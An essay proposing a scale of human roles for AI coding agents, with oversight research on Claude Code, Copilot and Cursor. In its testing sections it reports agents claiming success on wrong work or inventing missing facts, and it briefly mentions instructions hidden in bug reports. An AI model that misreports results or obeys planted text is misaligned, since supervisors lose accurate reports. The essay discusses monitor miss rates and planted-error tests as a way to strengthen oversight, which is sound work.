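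The scale classifies one *mode* of a product, a way of using it that gives the person a fixed set of duties. Each mode has a domain, made up of the tools the agent can use, the data it can reach and its permissions.

Some products already ask their users for most of this information. GitHub, which hosts software projects, sells a coding assistant called Copilot. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* describes tasks that a user defines once and Copilot runs on a schedule or in response to an event. The user chooses the instructions, the trigger, the AI model and the tools, and the automation can act in only one *repository*, where a project's code is stored. If these settings also included the person's role, they would be close to what SAE calls a usage specification.

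A domain should also state whose text the agent may act on. An outsider could hide instructions in a bug report, so by default GitHub ignores events triggered by people who lack permission to change the repository.

SAE International expects Level 3 and 4 features to refuse to operate outside their domains. Software can sometimes enforce such limits more easily than a car can. OpenAI's *Automations*, which covers unattended jobs in the coding agent Codex, describes a setting in which any attempt to change files outside the job's workspace fails. Codex also has a "full access" setting, but using it would not put a job in R5, because permission to act anywhere doesn't make the agent fit to do so.

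In other products the user has to narrow the domain herself. By default, scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read from and write to all of the user's connected services.

### Dividing the work

The user sets the goal. SAE leaves the choice of destination out of the driving task, and this scale likewise leaves out deciding what work to request and whether it is worth doing. A job that starts while everyone is asleep still serves a goal that a person chose. Planning how to reach the goal is part of the agent's work, even if the goal is as vague as "make the website faster". An agent that chose its own goals, as at the top of Reavis's scale, would fall outside this scale.

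Setting a goal is also different from approving everything the agent does to reach it. When Claude Code runs a scheduled task, it treats the user's saved instructions as its assignment, but Anthropic specifies that those instructions can't count as consent to particular actions during the run.

The remaining work has three parts:

| Part of the work | Counterpart in driving | Example: fixing a bug |
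|---|---|---|
| Carrying out steps | Steering, speed control and planning manoeuvres | Finding the cause, writing the change, running the tests |
| Checking results | Watching and responding | Noticing that the change breaks something else |
| Handling failure | Fallback | Undoing the change, or repairing the bug another way |

The second row fits agents better than it may seem to. A driver mostly watches the road, but SAE International also counts noticing the automation's own undiagnosed errors as part of that subtask, and looking for such errors is most of the work of checking an agent.

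An agent scale needs a counterpart to the minimal risk condition for handling failure. A reasonable one is a *safe stopping state*, in which the work is either as it was before the agent started or complete up to a point from which somebody else can continue. Programmers can often arrange this easily, because an agent can work on a *branch*, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main version of the code.

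Data is harder to restore. Replit, a platform for building software, lets users return a project to an earlier checkpoint, but by default this doesn't change the database. Users can choose to restore the database too, but this doesn't include the production database, which holds the live application's data. An agent that undid its code changes but left customers' records altered would not have reached a safe stopping state. An agent also couldn't undo an email it had sent, so a designer who wants the agent to handle its own failures may have to keep such actions out of the domain.

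### The five questions

As with J3016, the designer stops at the first answer that settles the category:

1. Does the agent keep carrying out steps of the task and responding to what it finds? If not, the mode is R0.
2. Does it carry out every kind of step the task needs? If not, it is R1.
3. Does the design rely on a person to check the results in normal operation? If so, it is R2.
4. Does the design rely on a person to take over when the agent can't continue? If so, it is R3.
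5. Does the mode work only in a stated domain? If so, it is R4, and if not, R5.

Question 1 screens out one-off help, such as a filter that blocks a single command to delete a folder.

Claude Code's scheduled tasks are a less obvious case. They normally run in "auto mode", in which a second AI model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the user's approval. This model works throughout the run, so it is more than one-off help, and it takes over part of the checking. But it decides only whether an action is acceptable, not whether the work is right. Anthropic warns that a run listed as "Succeeded" may not have completed the task, and tells users to read the transcript. A person still has to check the results, so the mode is R2.

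Question 2 requires a list of the kinds of step. SAE needs only two, steering and speed control, but agents do too many kinds of work for one standard list. The publisher would have to write a list for each task, and might be tempted to make it short. If "writing code" were the only step in fixing a bug, a tool that completes lines of code would seem to do everything. The list should therefore include everything a person would have to do without the agent.

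The answer to question 4 depends on what happens if nobody responds. Cursor's *CI autofix* describes an agent that tries to repair a proposed change that has failed its automatic tests. It ends with either a fix or a comment explaining why a human is needed. The comment resembles SAE's request to intervene, but if everyone ignores it, the change simply stays unfinished. It is closer to the alert from a Level 4 highway feature as the freeway ends. (This agent would probably still be R2, because somebody normally reviews the change before using it.)

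By contrast, an agent that deals with website outages may rely on an engineer. Cursor's *Automations* can start an agent when the alerting service PagerDuty reports an incident. Suppose the agent tries to restore the site and calls an engineer if it can't. If she sleeps through the call, the site stays down, so this design is R3.

### What each party has to do

| Category | The person | The agent |
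|---|---|---|
| R0: Worker, no agent | Does, checks and repairs everything | Gives one-off help at most |
| R1: Worker with an agent | Does the remaining steps, checks everything and handles failures | Does at least one kind of step, but not all |
| R2: Supervisor | Checks every result before relying on it, corrects mistakes and handles failures | Does every kind of step and stops when told |
| R3: On call | Stays reachable and takes over within a stated time | Also checks its results, recognises its limits and asks for help early enough |
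| R4: Client | Sets the goal and keeps the agent within its domain | Also resolves failures or reaches a safe stopping state |
| R5: Client, any domain | Sets the goal | Does the same without a domain limit |

In the R3 row, "a stated time" replaces the few seconds that a Level 3 car allows. An engineer on call for a website might have ten minutes, while someone on call for a monthly report might have a day. The designer has to work out how long the task can wait and tell the person that limit before she accepts the role.

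The table also doesn't show how an agent should stop. SAE International expects a Level 3 feature to give up the driving when its user asks, but a Level 4 feature may delay, for instance to move the car out of a high-speed convoy whose gaps are too small for a human driver. An R4 agent that is moving customer records could similarly finish or undo the current batch before it stops, because stopping immediately could leave the records half-moved. Anyone worried that the agent is misbehaving will also want an immediate stop, so the designer should probably provide both kinds of stop and explain what the immediate one may leave unfinished.

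R5 is the weakest part of the scale. SAE can define Level 5 by what a typically skilled driver can manage, because most drivers can handle most roads. No typical worker can do accounting, radiology and programming. A publisher could define R5 within one occupation, for example as any task a qualified programmer could do, but that is in effect a domain limit. It may be better to leave R5 empty than to let a company claim it for a product that merely has many tools.

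### Numbers or role names

Numbers are short, and a company can easily write a rule that applies to "R3 and above". But people may read the numbers as ranks, as they do with the driving levels.

Role names such as "supervisor" and "on call" give the person information she can act on. They are less precise than the level numbers, because R0 and R1 share the name "worker" and R4 and R5 share "client". The names could also mislead, since somebody told she is a supervisor may not realise that she has to read every line.

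Role names and level numbers can serve different readers. The product could show the role and its main duty when the user switches modes, for example "You are supervising. Check each change before you use it." Contracts and company rules could use the numbers. If there is room for only one, the role name seems the better choice, because a user who misunderstands her duty can do harm immediately.

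### Where approval before each action belongs

Many agents can ask for permission before they act. Reavis puts approval of every action at his Level 1, below approval of a whole plan. This ordering makes sense because a person who approves each action has more say than one who approves only the plan.

In a scale of roles, the category depends on why the agent consults the user. If it sends her every edit so that she can catch mistakes, she is checking the results and the mode is R2. The mode is also R2 if she reads all the edits together at the end, because both arrangements rely on her to find errors that the agent hasn't noticed. The workload and the risk may differ, so the publisher should say when she has to check.

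An agent that asks only when it can't settle a question itself may belong higher. SAE International describes a Level 4 vehicle that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle stays at Level 4 because it recognised the problem, stopped safely and does all the driving itself. An agent could be R4 on the same terms if it reliably recognised the questions it can't settle. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, since an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may not know which actions those are.

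Other requests concern the goal. A travel agent program that has found the right flight may ask whether the user wants to spend £900 on it. In every category, the user decides whether the trip is worth the money.

One prompt can mix these purposes. A user who sees "Approve this payment?" can't tell whether she is only authorising the expense or is also supposed to check the account number. The designer should say which, especially if nobody else will check the number.

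### Whether another agent may supervise

Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI agent, and some products already have agents review work. Cursor, for example, offers an agent that sends proposed code changes to suitable reviewers and can approve low-risk changes itself.

An agent can read far more changes than a person can, and it doesn't get bored. But two agents built on the same model may share blind spots. If the first writes a faulty calculation because it misunderstands a tax rule, the second may approve it for the same reason.

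The scale can cover a supervising agent if the publisher says where the system begins and ends. Suppose one agent writes code and another checks it, so no person has to check it. The writing agent is supervised, but from the person's point of view the two agents form one system that checks its own work. The combined mode is therefore R3 or R4, depending on who handles failures. "Supervisor" in the duties table always means a person, because the table is meant to show people what they have to do.

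A company can add a checker to its product and declare a higher category, but a checker that misses many errors would make the product defective in its declared role.

Another problem with Cursor's arrangement is that a change the agent wrongly considers low-risk might get no human review. A team can reduce this danger by defining "low-risk" with a rule that ordinary software can check, such as "changes only the help pages".

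### Four modes of GitHub Copilot

Copilot's modes show how the questions apply to a current product. GitHub's documentation covers much of the first three modes below, but a team would have to build the fourth.

**Inline completion.** *GitHub Copilot Cloud Agent*, a third-party guide, notes that Copilot offers completions in the developer's editor. As she types, it suggests what code might come next, and she accepts or ignores it. This mode is R1 because Copilot does one kind of step, writing code, and she does the rest.

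Requiring her acceptance is not enough to make a mode R0. If it were, an agent that did a whole project and asked her to approve each edit would be R0 too. There is a case for R0, because nothing changes until she accepts a suggestion, and SAE gives no level to systems that only inform the driver. But an accepted suggestion becomes part of the program, whereas a lane departure warning never steers the car.

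**Edits with approval.** GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an "agent mode" that edits files directly on the developer's computer. If she has to approve each edit, the mode is R2, because Copilot plans the work, writes the code and runs the tests while she checks what it does.

For a background task, the cloud agent works on a temporary machine instead. It can change one repository on one branch, run the tests, and return a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can review and *merge* into the main code. A session can last at most 59 minutes. The developer can leave while it runs, which might suggest a higher category than agent mode.

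It is still R2 because the guide tells developers to review the change and merge it when they are satisfied, and they have to do this even when Copilot has run tests. A reviewer can supervise a pull request after Copilot has finished because the change isn't merged until she approves it, whereas a driver has to supervise a lane change as it happens. The duty in this mode is therefore to check the change before merging it rather than to watch Copilot work.

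A company could try to claim R4 by defining the task as "produce a proposal". Copilot does that by itself, and if the session runs out of time, the main code is unchanged. But then almost any R2 agent could become R4 if its maker called the output a draft. To prevent this, the task should end only when the result takes effect, which here is at the merge.

GitHub announced scheduled automations in June 2026, in *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*. One documented use is a nightly job that looks for failing tests, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. Somebody has to review the draft, so this is R2 again. GitHub attributes the pull request to the person who created the automation and doesn't let that person approve it, so the reviewer must be somebody else. Airlines separate the pilot flying from the pilot monitoring for a similar reason.

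A team could build an automation that undoes its own changes, though GitHub's documentation doesn't describe one. Suppose a nightly job corrects outdated links in a project's help pages, publishes the new pages, tests every link and restores the old pages if any test fails. If the team designs the job so that nobody has to read the changes or respond to a failure, it would be R4, with the help pages as its domain.

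Related tools contain some of the parts. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes workflows in which the agent only requests actions and separate jobs carry out the permitted ones, which can include merging pull requests automatically. If such a workflow can't create a pull request, by default it opens an issue with a link to the work, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. Review Bot Automator's *Rollback System* saves a checkpoint before it changes code and restores the earlier state if any error occurs. Rollback alone isn't enough for R4 because a change can run without an error and still give wrong answers.

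| Mode | Carries out steps | Checks results | Handles failure | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline completion | Copilot suggests code, developer does the rest | Developer | Developer | R1 |
| Edits with approval | Copilot | Developer, before each edit | Developer | R2 |
| Background task | Copilot | Reviewer, before merging | Developer or reviewer | R2 |
| Self-reverting job, built by the team | Copilot | The job's own tests | The job, by restoring the old pages | R4 |

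The fourth mode also shows that an agent's maker can't always assign the category. A carmaker decides whether the driver has to supervise, but here the team decided that nobody would review the pages. Whoever configures the mode should therefore declare its category. A company may find these declarations hard to oversee, because any user who can change a repository can create an automation there, and GitHub hides it from everyone else, including the repository's administrators. They can still see the sessions it starts, so the label would be most useful on those sessions.

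### A strong model at R2 and a simple script at R4

The same model can work in two categories. GitHub's *Creating automations with Copilot cloud agent* lists the model and the tools as separate choices, so a team could use one strong model for both the background tasks at R2 and the help pages at R4. Switching to a stronger model would not change either category, because people's duties would stay the same.

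A much weaker program can be in a higher category than the strong model. Suppose the strong model attempts 100 bug fixes. It gets 95 right, and the other five are wrong but look right and pass every test. Somebody has to read all 100 to find the five, so the mode is R2.

Suppose a short script with no AI model installs 100 updates to software that a program depends on. Forty break something, and the tests catch 39, so the script restores the earlier version for those. Only 60 updates succeed, compared with the model's 95 fixes, but the script leaves one unnoticed mistake, while the model left five. If the team accepts that risk and doesn't require anyone to check the script's work, the script is R4. The five questions also apply to the script, even though it isn't an AI agent.

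The script's category depends on its tests and its domain, not on programming skill. Spotify's engineers run agents on thousands of software components. In *Background Coding Agents* (2025), they similarly asked what *environment* an agent needs to produce correct results as often as possible when no person directly supervises it.

### What to publish beside the category

The category doesn't measure how capable the agent is, so a publisher should also report how often the agent completes the stated task and how it counted completions. GitHub lets administrators see how many of the cloud agent's pull requests people merged. That figure is convenient but a poor measure of quality, because a hurried reviewer may merge a bad change and a team may reject a good one if its plans have changed.

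The stakes also need their own entry. An R2 agent might edit a hobby website or the software that sets drug doses in a hospital. The supervisor's role is the same in both cases, but a missed error could be trivial on the website and fatal in the hospital. A useful entry would include the worst plausible result of a mistake and whether anybody could reverse it.

Safety evidence should include the number of tasks, the mistakes that took effect, and who was checking at the time. As with Tesla's crash figures, a good record under supervision is weak evidence of how the agent would perform unsupervised, so a team that wants to stop reviewing also needs to know how many mistakes the reviewers caught.

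## Checking that people can perform the roles an agent leaves them

A person using an agent labeled R2 is supposed to check its results, but she can't do that if the agent works faster than she can read or if she can't tell a good result from a bad one. A publisher that assigns a role should therefore test whether its users can perform it. The test matters most for R2 and R3, because both rely on a person to deal with mistakes.

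| What to check | How to check it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Compare the hours of checking and helping the agents need with the hours the person has | Agents wait for answers, or she approves work within seconds |
| Requests for help | Give the agent tasks it can't complete and count how often it says so | The agent reports success, but the work is wrong |
| Context | Call someone to a half-finished task and ask her to finish or undo it | She starts again, or tells the agent to continue without knowing why it stopped |
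| Attention | Plant errors and count how many she catches | She approves them, often confidently |

### Time needed and time available

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer supervises three agents that each take 40 actions an hour, and she needs 30 seconds to check each action. The 120 checks fill her whole hour. If each agent instead checks its own work and asks for help twice an hour, and each request takes her five minutes, she can supervise up to six agents. Moving from R2 to R3 therefore doubles the number she can supervise, provided the agents catch their own mistakes.

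Even six agents are too many, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and the agents do other work in the meantime, a request waits an average of five minutes before she starts on it with four agents, and 12.5 minutes with five. With six, the backlog keeps growing. If the work can wait only ten minutes, five agents are too many, even though she would be busy for only 50 minutes of the hour.

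In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this competition for one person's attention. In their example, two coding agents stop at the same time, one to ask which time zone defines a business day and the other to ask whether a customer can combine two discounts. They prove that no rule that considers each agent separately can always give the best result. Their method, which considers tasks in pairs, reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. But they assume that the person always answers correctly, so their model doesn't account for errors in her judgement.

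Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, asked 16 developers how many agents they would be comfortable supervising. The average was 2.56 with ordinary tools and 4.00 with a planning tool and a dashboard that showed what each agent was doing. The developers also completed 63% more tasks per minute with the new tools, but they did not feel significantly more in control or better at redirecting the agents. The experiment did not require them to review code, so four is how many agents they felt able to keep track of, and they may be able to check the work of fewer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that almost 29% of Codex users within OpenAI had already managed five or more agents at once.

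### A company whose reviewers ran short of time

In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise.

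Human reviewers did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. By the end, AI reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests.

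The steady revert rate is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It doesn't show that reviewers were catching the mistakes, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, so careless review could also keep the rate low. The revert rate also excludes faults that developers fix in other ways and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The data fit three explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer caught, people may never have caught much, or the faults may not have surfaced yet.

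Other organisations show a similar decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 of them. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes with traceable AI use, and 46% as many on other changes. Those other changes may include AI-written code that the analysis could not detect.

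### Whether the agent asks for help

An R3 design depends on the agent recognising that it needs help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

This is encouraging, but it counts only the questions Claude asked. A tester also needs to know how often Claude should have asked and didn't. She could give an agent 20 tasks that each lack an essential fact, such as which customers should receive a refund. If the agent asks on 18 and invents an answer on the other two, the person on call would never hear about those two.

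A fixed rule can also make an agent hand over to a person, without relying on the agent's own judgement. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model screens Claude's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude stops and hands the decision to the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user to ask, the run ends.

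Someone still has to notice the agent's request. In interviews with 14 other developers, Long and colleagues found that developers most reliably missed questions and errors, the signals that needed the quickest response. One described coming back to a session and finding it "stuck there". Logging how long each request waited would reveal this problem.

### Whether the person has enough context

A person on call usually arrives in the middle of a task she hasn't been following. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm run three tasks at once with a web-browsing agent. One participant said of a missed step, "it's hard for me to go back".

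The participants also missed small errors that spoiled the result. Working with the agent, they got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In a pizza order, the agent's log recorded three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Even so, a publisher should measure how many errors a new display helps people catch, because asking whether they feel better informed could be misleading.

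*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise an agent while it works, because reviewing its output cannot reliably catch its errors. This is clearly right for actions nobody can undo. But for code that still has to be merged, watching every step would bring back the 120 checks an hour for little benefit.

### What approvals and interruptions show

Attention is harder to measure, because a supervisor who clicks "approve" after careful thought leaves the same record as one who clicks it by habit. In Anthropic's data, users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session they do so in over 40%. They also interrupt more turns, with the share rising from about 5% to 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

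Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still actively monitoring Claude. That is plausible, but someone who has turned off approvals has few other ways to intervene while it works. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also don't count the mistakes that nobody interrupted.

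Approval rates have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and in August that they approved 97%. If 3% of requests were bad, a perfect supervisor would also approve 97%. To find out whether people are paying attention, a tester has to know which requests they should have refused.

### Planted errors

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

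Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what a careful engineer would catch on her own system. The decline during a session is more worrying, because testers had no more at stake early in a session than late in it. In Anthropic's March evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, a set that included actions employees had refused.

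Supervising an agent means noticing when harmless-looking work is wrong, as well as refusing dangerous commands. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people, who each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

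Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The researchers traced where the checking failed:

| Step reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
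| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Most people checked something, so a reminder to "check carefully" would probably have helped little. They had the most trouble choosing what to check. Many reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code.

Participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. At the slower pace, a developer could finish only five or six such tasks an hour. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A publisher should therefore test people whose programming skills match those of its actual users.

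The timing of a planted error can change the result. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when the agent did a task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so the effect may be smaller than it looks. Still, a tester should plant some errors after a long run of good work, when supervisors are probably least suspicious.

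The test also needs many planted errors, because a supervisor who catches eight out of ten might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Before the test, the publisher should decide what catch rate is good enough, given the harm a missed error could do. Someone must remove each planted error before it takes effect, as Anthropic did by changing only the text its testers saw.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. A team that planted errors in its everyday work would get more relevant evidence, and its supervisors might improve if they learned the results. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of that improvement.

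### Redesigning the role or changing the label

If people fail a check, the publisher can redesign the role or relabel the mode. Redesign is the response that fits a scale based on design intent, because a mode's category doesn't change when people perform their role badly.

If supervisors miss most of the errors in an R2 mode, it would be wrong to relabel the mode R4 just because nobody is effectively checking. The agent would get a higher level because supervision failed, and it would still make the same errors. It would be equally wrong to relabel an unreliable R4 mode as R2 without changing anything else, because the user would get a duty without the time or information to perform it.

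A new label is justified if a redesign changes what the person has to do, or if the old label misdescribed the design. For example, if a publisher advertises a mode as R4 but instructs users to read every result, the correct label was always R2.

Anthropic's auto mode is an example of redesign. People were bad at judging a long series of commands, so Anthropic gave most of that work to a classifier. The mode is still R2, but the user has fewer decisions to make, which may help her concentrate. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

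The redesign does not solve the problem in *Looks Fine to Me*, where people failed to find errors in finished work. A publisher could reduce it by giving each supervisor fewer agents, listing the requirements that the automatic tests don't cover, or removing tasks whose errors supervisors can't detect. If people still fail the check, the publisher should stop relying on them to catch those errors. It could give the work back to a person, or withdraw the mode until the agent can handle its own failures.
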